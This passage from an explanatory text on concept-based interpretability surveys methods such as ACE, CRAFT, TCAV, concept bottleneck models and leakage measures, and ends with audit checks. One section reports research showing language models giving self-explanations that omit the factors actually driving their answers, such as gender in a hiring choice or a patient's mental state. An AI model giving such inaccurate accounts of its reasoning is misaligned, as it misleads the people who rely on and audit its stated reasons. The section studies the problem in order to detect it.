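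Ghorbani and colleagues tested the concepts' importance without human participants. They took 1,000 new photographs and removed the discovered concepts one by one, starting with the most important. After the top five were removed, the model misclassified over 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. They also removed concepts in random and reverse order for comparison. In another test, they pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the model assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class, so its classification of those classes hardly depended on how the parts were arranged.

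The list for "basketball" shows why a discovered concept can be more informative than one the auditor thought of. The most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. Jerseys meet all three requirements, including importance, which here means importance to the model. A person has to judge whether the model *should* rely on them.

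Participants in these tests picked out images that did not belong and named groups of segments. They had no decision to make, such as whether to accept or override an output, and they did not look for a fault or challenge a result. The tests show that people can recognise ACE's concepts and that the model's accuracy depends on the image regions involved. They give no evidence on whether a doctor or an auditor would do her job better with ACE's list of concepts.

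ACE also has technical weaknesses, some of which Ghorbani and colleagues describe. It can return near-duplicates, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts. It occasionally returns a group that makes no sense, though no such group reached the top five for any class. It finds only concepts that form a patch of pixels. Resizing may also be a problem for medical images, because it discards a segment's original size. A dermatologist cares how large a dot is and whether it lies at the edge of the mole, but a small segment cut out around the dot and resized would show neither.

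### Mixtures instead of groups

K-means puts each segment in exactly one group, so a segment that shows both black dots and a pen mark has to count as one or the other. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) allows a segment to contain several concepts in different amounts. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation as a sum of shared concept vectors with coefficients that are never negative.

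Suppose a layer has three numbers, "dots" has the vector (1, 0, 1) and "pen mark" has (0, 1, 1). An activation of (2, 1, 3) is then 2 parts dots and 1 part pen mark. The algorithm finds the vectors and the coefficients (here 2 and 1) together, by making the sums match the activations of many image crops as closely as possible. Fel and colleagues use rectangular crops because filling the area around a segment with grey can distort its activation. They also choose photographs by the model's prediction rather than the correct label, to include the concepts behind its mistakes.

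If a person can't make sense of a concept, CRAFT can divide it into sub-concepts. The software takes the 10% of crops with the most of that concept and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged things it later treats alike. In a small test, about three quarters of both experts and laypeople thought a given crop fitted better with the sub-concept than with the original concept.

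In the same study, 36 machine learning experts picked the odd one out of five crops 70% of the time for CRAFT's undivided concepts, and 37 laypeople did so 61% of the time. Both figures are far below ACE's 99%. The questionnaires used different pictures, so the results can't be used to rank the two methods, but they show that people don't always recognise discovered concepts with near-perfect accuracy.

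CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. Slopes in deep networks are noisy, and they describe only tiny changes. Fel and colleagues instead multiply each concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, recompute the output many times and measure how much each concept contributes to the variation. Their measure is the total Sobol index:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

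*Y* is the output, and $M_{\sim i}$ is the random multipliers of all concepts except *i*. The numerator is the average variation that remains when only concept *i* can change. If dots can raise a score by at most 0.8 and the pen mark by at most 0.5, and they act independently, the index is 0.64/0.89, or 0.72, for dots and 0.28 for the pen mark. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of this index, the model's score fell faster than when they followed the TCAV ranking. But the index has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a concept raised or lowered the score.

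For a single photograph, CRAFT draws a separate heat map for each concept. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT's maps point to two concepts, which the researchers interpret as dirt and the ski trousers people wear to clear snow.

CRAFT's main experiment tested whether people could use what they had learned, which ACE's tests did not. Participants studied photographs with the model's predictions and an explanation, then predicted the model's output for new photographs. The table shows the percentage they got right in the last of three sessions.

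| Task | No explanation | GradCAM saliency map | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased model | 62.9 | 84.1 | 72.7 | 95.5 |
| Leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart | 78.6 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 85.5 |
| Red fox or kit fox, with complex errors | 58.8 | 54.1 | 46.1 | 49.4 |

CRAFT helped people greatly with the biased model. With the leaves, it did roughly as well as the better saliency maps, such as SmoothGrad, which reached 86.3%. With the foxes, people who saw explanations from either concept method did worse than people who saw none, and Fel and colleagues say that no method has yet beaten the baseline on this task. Concepts may help most when a model follows a simple rule that people can put into words. Predicting a model's outputs is fairly close to what an auditor does, but these participants were not deciding anything about a patient or an applicant.

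### One formula for several methods

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that ACE, CRAFT and several related methods solve versions of one problem. Put the activations of many cases into a table *A*, with one row per case. Each method looks for a list of concept vectors *V* and a table of coefficients *U* such that

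$$A\approx UV^{\mathsf T}$$

and the methods differ in the rules they impose on the coefficients and vectors.

| Technique | Rule | Relative error on one network |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | Each case consists of exactly one concept | 0.66 |
| Non-negative factorisation (CRAFT) | Concepts can only add, never subtract | 0.57 |
| Principal component analysis | Concept vectors are at right angles to each other | 0.54 |
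| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes the coefficients, and only a few can be non-zero | Not compared |

The error is the part of the activations that the concepts do not reproduce, relative to the size of the activations. Principal component analysis has the smallest error, but it gives every case some amount of every concept, including negative amounts, which people find hard to interpret. Fel and colleagues prefer non-negative factorisation as a compromise.

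A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the activations of the model under study. One half turns an activation into a list of coefficients, most of them zero, and the other half rebuilds the activation from the matching concept vectors. Once trained, it can describe a new case in a single pass, whereas CRAFT must solve a small optimisation problem for each one. Its concepts are also unnamed, so a person must inspect the cases with the highest coefficients and decide what they have in common.

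Even the best technique in the table leaves more than half of the activations' size unexplained, and no concept covers what the model does with that remainder. A list of concepts may therefore look complete when it isn't.

Splitting the score among concepts is easiest in the layer just before the output, where the model only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the activation (2, 1, 3) from before gives a class score of 1.3. The 2 parts of dots contribute 0.8 of that score, and the 1 part of pen mark contributes the other 0.5. Fel and colleagues prove that in this layer four common importance methods, including Integrated Gradients, give the best possible ranking of concepts by three standard tests of faithfulness.

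The slope in the last layer is the same for every case, so a concept's TCAV score there can only be 0 or 1. Users need an earlier layer to get a graded score, and their results depend on which one they pick.

Fel and colleagues also summarise many cases by computing each concept's importance for every photograph and noting which concept came top. A concept's prevalence is how often it comes top, and its reliability is the model's accuracy on the photographs where it does. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel came top in 90% of cases. When "pile of round, yellow objects" came top, the model was right only 40% of the time. An auditor could do more with these two numbers than with a single importance score, because she can see which cases to examine first. Fel and colleagues also used the analysis to explain individual errors, such as an orange that the model labelled as a lemon because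 of its peel.

### Concepts within a single case

A doctor treating one patient needs the concepts for that patient. Concept relevance propagation works backwards from a single output. It builds on an older technique that divides the output among the units of the last layer in proportion to their contributions, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and so on down to the pixels. The total stays the same at every layer. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) adds a filter, so that only the shares passing through chosen units continue downwards.

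Suppose a melanoma score of 10 is divided between two channels, with 7 attributed to the first and 3 to the second. A channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern anywhere in the image. An ordinary map would combine the two contributions, but a map filtered to the first channel shows only the pixels behind the 7. If those pixels are black dots, the doctor learns where the evidence is and that it accounts for 7 of the 10 points. For simplicity, the method often treats each channel as one concept, but a channel may respond to more than one. If it responded to both dots and specks of dirt, its map would be misleading.

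ConEx (Elisha et al., 2026) starts from named attributes, which a language model lists for each class, so it avoids unnamed channels. The method keeps an attribute only if segmentation software finds it in at least 15% of the class's photographs and the attribute passes a test of how well it covers the object. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts.

ConEx also finds a concept's direction more simply, by subtracting the average activation of 100 segments without the concept from the average of 100 segments with it. If the averages are (1, 1) and (3, 1), the direction is (2, 0). Elisha and colleagues cite evidence that this method is less sensitive to unusual examples than a linear classifier. They also mask a segment's surroundings at every layer of the network to avoid the distortion from grey filling.

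In a test, 58 people each saw a photograph of everyday objects with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five options. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with a third method, compared with 20% for guessing.

Because ConEx takes its concept names from a language model, it can find only the concepts that the model lists. "Yellow beak" is an obvious attribute to list for a bird, but a list for melanoma is unlikely to include a clinic's camera or a surgeon's pen. ACE and CRAFT could find these without anyone suggesting them. Elisha and colleagues also warn that social biases in the language model could carry over into the explanations. ConEx's maps currently work only for convolutional networks, an older type of image model, though its class-level scores also work for transformers.

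### Grouping the columns of a table

Tables need simpler methods, because their columns already have names and only need to be grouped. Lenders had such a grouping long before machine learning. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the credit score of the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) combines five categories: the applicant's record of past payments (35%), the amount she owes (30%), the age of her credit history (15%), recently opened credit (10%) and the variety of her credit types (10%). Each category is a subscale, a partial score that summarises several related columns.

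The same group had already built a machine learning model with this structure for a public competition that FICO ran in 2018. The data covered about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for credit, with 23 columns for each. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, divided the columns into 10 subscales of one to four columns each, according to their meaning. If $P_k$ is the set of columns in subscale *k*, its value for applicant *x* is

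$$r_k(x)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{p\in P_k} f_p(x_p)\Bigr)$$

where $f_p$ gives a number of points for the applicant's value in column *p*, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Each subscale is thus a small model of its own, which estimates the risk of default from its few columns. The final step weights the ten results, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability again.

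The points come from simple tables. For a column called "external risk estimate", an applicant gets 1.799 points for a value of up to 63, 1.017 for 64 to 70, and so on down to −1.094 for 81 or more. Chen and colleagues make the points for such columns move in only one direction, so a better value can never raise the estimated risk.

One applicant in the demonstration has an estimated risk of 95.2%. The two largest contributions are 1.973 points for delinquency, meaning late payments, and 1.947 points for how long she has held her accounts. Within delinquency, the main factors are a recent late payment and the share of accounts she has always paid on time. A loan officer can start with the subscale and then look at the columns behind it. Because the points and weights are the same for everyone, the risk team checks the model in the same terms the loan officer uses for one applicant.

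Subscales also group correlated columns, such as card balance and monthly repayments, so the loan officer reads their total. A bank that wants to keep its existing model can get some of this benefit by adding up the Shapley values in each group. Neither approach helps when the correlated columns are in different groups.

Chen and colleagues report that their model was as accurate as other common machine learning models on this dataset. They attribute this partly to the data, in which every column was already meaningful, so the result doesn't imply that the same structure would be accurate with pixels. FICO's experts gave the work an award, but the researchers had chosen the groups themselves, from the description of the data. No experiment tested whether loan officers would have grouped the columns in the same way.

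### Building the concepts into the model

Every method for images so far explains a model that someone has already trained, and its concepts only approximate what that model computes. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the concepts built in. As *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes it, the model first predicts concepts that people have specified, then computes its output from those predictions alone:

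$$\hat y=f(g(x))$$

The first part, *g*, turns the photograph *x* into a list of named concept values. The second part, *f*, computes the output from this list alone.

Suppose *g* estimates three signs for a mole: black dots at 0.9, grey patterns at 0.8 and thick branched lines at 0.4. If *f* multiplies these by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and adds the results, the melanoma score is 0.54 + 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.82. This sum explains the patient's score, and the three weights explain the whole class, so nobody has to estimate the signs' importance afterwards. The melanoma system of Chanda and colleagues has the same basic structure, but it counts signs instead of computing a weighted sum.

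Training such a model takes extra labelling, because someone has to record which concepts each photograph shows as well as the diagnosis. Builders can then train the two parts separately or together. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes an independent version, in which *g* learns to predict the true concepts from images and *f* learns to predict the diagnosis from the true concepts. In a joint version, training rewards accurate concepts and accurate diagnoses at the same time. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks in grading knee arthritis and identifying bird species.

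A CBM's intermediate values describe the case itself, such as whether a mole has black dots, so a dermatologist can check them by looking at the mole. The credit model with subscales also computes ten intermediate values and combines them, but these are risk estimates, and nobody can tell from an applicant's file whether her true delinquency risk was 0.4 or 0.7.

If she finds that a value is wrong, she can change it. An intervention replaces one or more of the predicted concept values and recomputes the output. In the notation of *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), *S* is the set of concepts that the person corrects, and the new output is

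$$\hat y_{\text{new}}=f(\tilde c),\qquad \tilde c=\{\hat c_{\setminus S},\,c_S\}$$

where $c_S$ holds the corrected values and $\hat c_{\setminus S}$ the remaining predictions. If the dots turn out to be dirt on the lens, the dermatologist sets that value from 0.9 to 0, and the melanoma score falls from 0.82 to 0.28.

Some CBMs store each concept as a raw number that can take any value, and convert it to a probability only for display. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite raw number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that builders avoid this by using the 5th percentile of the raw values for "absent" and the 95th for "present". Correcting a concept to "absent" in such a model therefore sets it to a typical low value, so the output may fall less than the dermatologist expects. The output will also respond less if information about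 the diagnosis has bypassed the named concepts during training, a fault that *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tries to measure.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* makes clear that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not anything in the world. If a bank's model has overestimated an applicant's debt burden, correcting the value gives the output the model would have computed from the right figure. It doesn't show whether paying off some of her debt would make her less likely to default.

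## How can a concept explanation be wrong about the model?

A concept explanation can be easy to read but unfaithful to the model without anyone noticing. For example, "irregular border raised the score" sounds right to a dermatologist even if the border didn't affect the classifier's output. The error can come from the examples that define a concept, the name someone gives it, or the way the model uses concept values.

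### The same model with different examples

TCAV and similar methods need photographs with labelled concepts, and researchers mostly use whichever labelled collection exists. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of collection matters. They took one network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, once with 19,733 photographs from the ADE20k collection and once with 10,103 from Pascal.

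One method explains a network by fitting a weighted sum of concepts to its predictions. For the same network, this method gave different explanations depending on which dataset supplied the concepts. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "cornfield", they were field and plant with ADE20k, but tyre and dog with Pascal.

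Ramaswamy and colleagues also computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts from each collection. They compared the two vectors for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was below 0.1, although most vectors separated their own examples well. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many directions can separate the same photographs, so good separation doesn't show that the network uses that direction.

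The researchers suspect that the explanations differ because the photo collections differ. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data. A hospital can follow this advice only if the model's seller describes that data.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the class they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder for a simple classifier to learn than "bathroom". A network probably doesn't recognize a bathroom by first recognizing five things that are harder to learn. The test is indirect, because the simple classifiers used the activations of a different network, but Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts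 that are easy to learn.

### A name that the model does not share

Some methods attach a concept name to a single unit of the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues used one of these, NetDissect, to label 123 units twice, once with the ADE20k image collection and once with Pascal, and 60 units received very different names. Unit 239 was "pool table" according to ADE20k and "horse" according to Pascal. Few of these differences can be explained by a unit responding to two unrelated things, which would make both names partly right, because the name from one collection usually scored below the threshold for a match in the other. NetDissect picks the best match from the available names, even when none of them fits.

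People who name the picture groups from ACE or CRAFT can make the same mistake. The odd-one-out tests of those methods show that people agree about what a group has in common, but thirty people could agree on "police logo" while the network responds to any patch of blue and white. New photographs would show whether the name is right. If it is, the activation should be high for police logos in other colours and low for blue-and-white objects unrelated to the police.

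### Layers that disagree and concepts that overlap

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of coloured, textured shapes so they would know which concepts defined each class. They computed TCAV scores in several layers of a trained network. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another, although both layers represented the shape clearly.

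To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues use a score that is 1 when all layers agree on whether a concept raises or lowers the class score, and 0 when they split evenly. If three layers out of four agree, the score is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for the shapes and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, but 23% of the scores for the shapes and 14% for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. The researchers suggest that each layer represents a different aspect of a concept. A seller who reports only one layer's result may, knowingly or not, have picked the most favorable one.

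Another fault is entanglement, where the direction for one concept also points towards a second one. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on shapes in which everything red was a triangle, then examined the class "striped triangles". Colour has no bearing on this class, but "red" received a high TCAV score. It did not score highly for another network trained on shapes in which every combination was equally common. The first network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it relied on red, although perfect accuracy can't rule out a small contribution from colour.

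They then applied the same checks to a melanoma classifier, and the first results looked reassuring. Irregular versions of the clinical signs scored highly for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers.

The directions behind these scores were poor. Those trained against random photographs identified the clinical signs only 50–65% of the time, where guessing gets 50%. Training against photographs without the sign raised this to 60–75%, but then the direction for "regular blood vessels" was more similar to the one for "irregular blood vessels" than to any other. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of directions can give meaningful scores for the clinical signs. Anyone who had judged the explanation by its agreement with medical knowledge would have accepted it.

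They recommend computing directions in several layers, checking that the directions for related and opposite concepts are as similar or dissimilar as they should be, and mapping where in the image each direction responds. In the melanoma classifier, the direction for "dark borders" responded mostly to the top edge of the photograph. It became more accurate after they added flipped copies of the examples.

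### Association taken for cause

A concept can accompany a high score without causing it. Suppose a melanoma classifier gives 0.8 to every mole with black dots and 0.2 to every mole without them, and nothing else affects its output. A clinic photographs 200 moles, 100 with dots and 100 without. Its doctors place a ruler beside 80 of the moles with dots and beside none of the others. The average score is 0.8 for photographs with a ruler and 0.3 for those without. This difference of 0.5 comes entirely from the dots, so editing out the rulers would not change any score.

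Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure that gives the ruler its true value of zero. For a concept *C*, a classifier *f* and an image *I*,

$$\text{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

where *do* means that someone adds or removes the concept and leaves everything else in the image alone. The effect of the dots in this example is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

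Goyal and colleagues tested TCAV on pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. Recolouring the bars nevertheless did not change the trained network's output, so it was not using colour, yet TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. When the researchers raised both percentages to 99%, the network relied on colour, with a causal effect of 0.58, and the TCAV score was again 1.0. An auditor with only the TCAV scores could not have told the two networks apart.

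Removing an object from a real photograph is harder than recolouring a bar, so Goyal and colleagues trained a second network to generate pairs of images that differ only in the concept. To check the estimated effects, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, where they could compute the true effect. In two of these tests, the true effects were 0.13 and 0.69, and the estimates were 0.15 and 0.65. But the generator can make mistakes. For example, if cars and bicycles usually appear together in its training data, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle.

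Concepts can also cause each other. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, combine the classifier and an image generator with a causal model, which states how a change in one concept affects the others. Their measure is the probability of sufficiency:

$$P\bigl(\hat y_{do(z=z')}=\hat y'\mid x,\hat y\bigr)$$

This is the probability that the classifier, which gave case *x* the answer ŷ, would have given it the other answer, ŷ′, if the value of concept *z* had been *z*′.

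Suppose the clinic buys a second classifier that outputs "melanoma" whenever it detects a ruler. Painting dots onto a photograph without a ruler would not change the output, so the probability of sufficiency for dots is 0 if the causal model treats dots and rulers as independent. But if the mole had really had dots, a doctor would have placed a ruler beside it 80% of the time, and a causal model that includes this link gives a probability of 0.8. Both figures are correct, but the first shows that the classifier cannot recognise dots, while the second predicts what would happen to patients in this clinic. An auditor who mistook the second figure for evidence that the classifier recognises dots would approve a classifier that only detects rulers.

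Bjøru and colleagues tested the framework on classifiers of celebrity faces. Among people the classifier had labelled young, changing only the hair to grey would change the label to "old" for 58% of the men and 18% of the women. They also compared their measure with TCAV on a classifier of attractiveness. Among women it labelled unattractive, "arched eyebrows" had a TCAV score of 0.995, but adding them was enough to change the label for only 3.4% of the young women in that group.

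These numbers don't strictly contradict each other, because a TCAV score counts even a tiny increase, while a probability of sufficiency counts only a change of label. But *removing* arched eyebrows changed the label to "attractive" for 8.5% of the young women who had them, which is hard to reconcile with a TCAV score near 1. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts may have inflated the TCAV score. Their figures depend on generated images, some of poor quality, and on a causal model in which a language model chose the direction of most links.

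### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Explanations from concept bottleneck models can also be wrong about the model, even though these models compute their output from concept values by design. A concept value is usually a probability, which can carry more information than a yes or a no. Suppose a model gives black dots a value of 0.95 in photographs from a specialist clinic, where most moles are malignant, and 0.75 in photographs from elsewhere. A dermatologist reads both as "dots present". But the second part of the model can learn that the higher value comes from the specialist clinic, and raise the melanoma score accordingly. The concept's value then carries information about the answer beyond the concept itself, which is called leakage.

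*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports an experiment in which a model learned random concept labels and predicted the answer from its estimates of them. With enough random concepts, the model came close to the accuracy it could have reached with all the original features. Because the concepts meant nothing, an explanation in terms of them would have been worthless.

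*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) examines why builders tolerate leakage. A model predicts the answer better when its second part trains on predicted concept probabilities than when it trains on the true concepts, but its concepts are less accurate and interventions on them are less effective. The paper identifies two causes of leakage, a list of concepts that is insufficient for the task and a concept predictor that is too simple. If three signs are not enough to diagnose melanoma, for example, training rewards the model for encoding the missing information in the probabilities it predicts for those signs.

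To reduce leakage, the same researchers proposed rounding each value to yes or no before computing the output, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes. The dermatologist's 0.95 and 0.75 would then both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) likewise links leakage to unrounded values. Rounding reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. In the experiment with random concepts, rounded values predicted the answer less well than probabilities, but their predictions also improved as the number of concepts grew.

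High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young". The paper proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the answer. One simple classifier predicts the answer from the true values of these concepts, and another predicts it from the model's values. If the second classifier is more accurate, the model's values contain information beyond the concepts.

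Other tests measure the extra information directly. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a measure called concept-task leakage, which for one concept is

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{R_{\text{model}}-R_{\text{true}}}{U}$$

Here *U* is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the case. $R_{\text{model}}$ is how much of that uncertainty the model's value for the concept removes, and $R_{\text{true}}$ is how much the true value removes. A negative result counts as zero. If half the moles are melanomas, *U* is 1 bit. If the true presence of dots removes 0.3 bits and the model's value for dots removes 0.5, the leakage is 0.2. A companion measure, inter-concept leakage, detects when the model's values for two concepts carry more information about each other than the true values do.

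*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both measures for four designs, from one training run each.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding (several numbers per concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model looks best because its leakage scores are near zero, but they are that low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Nothing leaks through the concepts because they don't determine the output. A leakage score can also be low because the concept predictions are poor. A predicted value that is often wrong about the dots loses information, and this loss can cancel out what has leaked in.

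### When a language model writes its own reasons

A language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences about concepts, but those sentences may leave out the concepts that influenced the answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, and concluded that people should not trust such explanations in general.

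In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

To measure this systematically, the researchers used a second language model to list the concepts in each question and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answered every version 50 times. A concept's causal effect is how much the answers shift when it is changed or removed, and its explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present it as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across concepts. It is near 1 when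 the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answers, and negative when they favour concepts that don't.

The table shows the results for 30 deliberately ambiguous questions that test for social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
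| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, and all three date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Individual cases are more informative. One medical question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food, and asked for the best long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, at 0.32, but no explanation mentioned it. The explanations all cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, so a doctor checking the stated reasons would have checked her pulse and blood pressure rather than her mental state.

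GPT-4o was given a question about a rich man and a low-income man who were helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements, and the model had to say who was "generally incompetent". It nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth from the question, the model often chose the man who had asked for help. Ambiguity alone therefore can't explain the model's caution. The researchers point to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers.

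GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, even though wealth substantially affected its answers and its explanations cited wealth only 2% of the time. Explanations can have a good overall correlation and still leave out an important concept, so users need the effects of individual concepts as well as the overall score. The method itself can also be wrong, because the second language model sometimes made mistakes and some correlated concepts were hard to separate.

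### Would an interpretable model avoid the problem?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that people should build interpretable models instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision and says that most people never try to build an alternative. The failures of TCAV support Rudin's criticism. A separate explanation simplifies a complicated function, so it must be wrong somewhere, and its users can't tell where.

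The credit model with subscales is an example of what Rudin means. The loan officer can read every point that enters an applicant's score in a table, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong.

A concept bottleneck model for photographs meets Rudin's standard only in part. Anyone can read the weights that turn three clinical signs into a melanoma score, but a deep network still turns the pixels into those signs, and leakage occurs in that step. The dermatologist can know that dots have a value of 0.95 and a weight of 0.6 without knowing that the value partly reflects which clinic took the photograph. Rudin's advice is therefore easiest to follow for tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, and an image model that appears to meet the standard may still need testing.

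Builders can reduce leakage by rounding the predicted concept values and training the second part on the true ones. But Havasi and colleagues' results suggest that this lowers accuracy unless the list of concepts is sufficient for the task, and in medicine perhaps nobody knows the full list. Even with some leakage, a bottleneck model is easier to check than a black box with a TCAV explanation. A dermatologist can compare the model's value for dots with the mole in front of her, whereas nobody has a correct TCAV score to compare with the reported one.

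### Checks a buyer or regulator could demand

Most of these experiments can double as acceptance tests. Passing them doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, but failing one is a good reason to reject it. A buyer or regulator could ask the seller to do the following:

- Repeat the explanation with a second set of examples from the buyer's own cases, and report which of the top concepts change.
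- Report scores for several layers, and show that opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vessels, do not have similar directions.
- Add and remove important concepts in real cases and report how the output changes. If a generator makes the edits, run the two controls that Goyal and colleagues propose. The class label itself should have a strong effect, and a random dummy concept should have almost none. In their test on coloured digits, the effects were 0.152 and 0.003.
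- For a concept bottleneck model, report accuracy with rounded and unrounded values alongside the leakage measures. Then hold the concept values fixed and swap the photograph. If the output changes, the model is bypassing its concepts.
- For a language model, change details such as gender or a key symptom in the buyer's own questions, and compare the shift in the answers with how often the explanations mention that detail.

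The editing tests require only submitting cases and reading the outputs, so a regulator can run them without the seller's help. Tests of layers and directions require the model's activations. Leakage measures require the predicted concept values and a set of cases that experts have labeled with the true values. A hospital may have to pay its own dermatologists to label these cases.

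## Can concepts show an auditor what a model has wrongly learned?

A model can reach high accuracy through a spurious correlation, because its test cases usually come from the same collection as its training cases. If most melanomas in the collection have a ruler beside them, a classifier that detects rulers will do well in both training and testing. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for hip fractures that relied on the type of X-ray scanner. Researchers call such reliance a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

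An auditor wants to find such a fault before a hospital with a different scanner uses the model. Accuracy on the original collection won't help her find it, so she has to find out what the model responds to.

### The steps of a concept audit

Suppose a hospital's quality team audits the melanoma classifier. A full audit has five steps:

1. List the concepts. Software runs the classifier on thousands of photographs and groups what it responds to, or the team draws up its own list.
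2. Rank the concepts by their effect on the output, so that the team looks at the most influential ones first.
3. Ask dermatologists which concepts should not matter. Black dots pass, and a ruler does not.
4. Test the suspects. The team removes the ruler from some photographs, adds it to others and recomputes the output.
5. Have the developers fix the confirmed faults, then repeat the audit, because a retrained model may have found another shortcut.

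Shared concepts save the team most of the work in the third step. Reading saliency maps for 10,000 photographs at ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours. ACE produces 25 groups of image segments per class, which the team could review in 50 minutes per class at two minutes per group. This is faster because the team can review a ruler that appears in 300 photographs as one group instead of in 300 separate maps.

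ACE drops small groups, so it can miss rare faults. If a pen mark misled the classifier in only three cases, ACE would probably never show it to the dermatologists.

### A source tag in horse photographs

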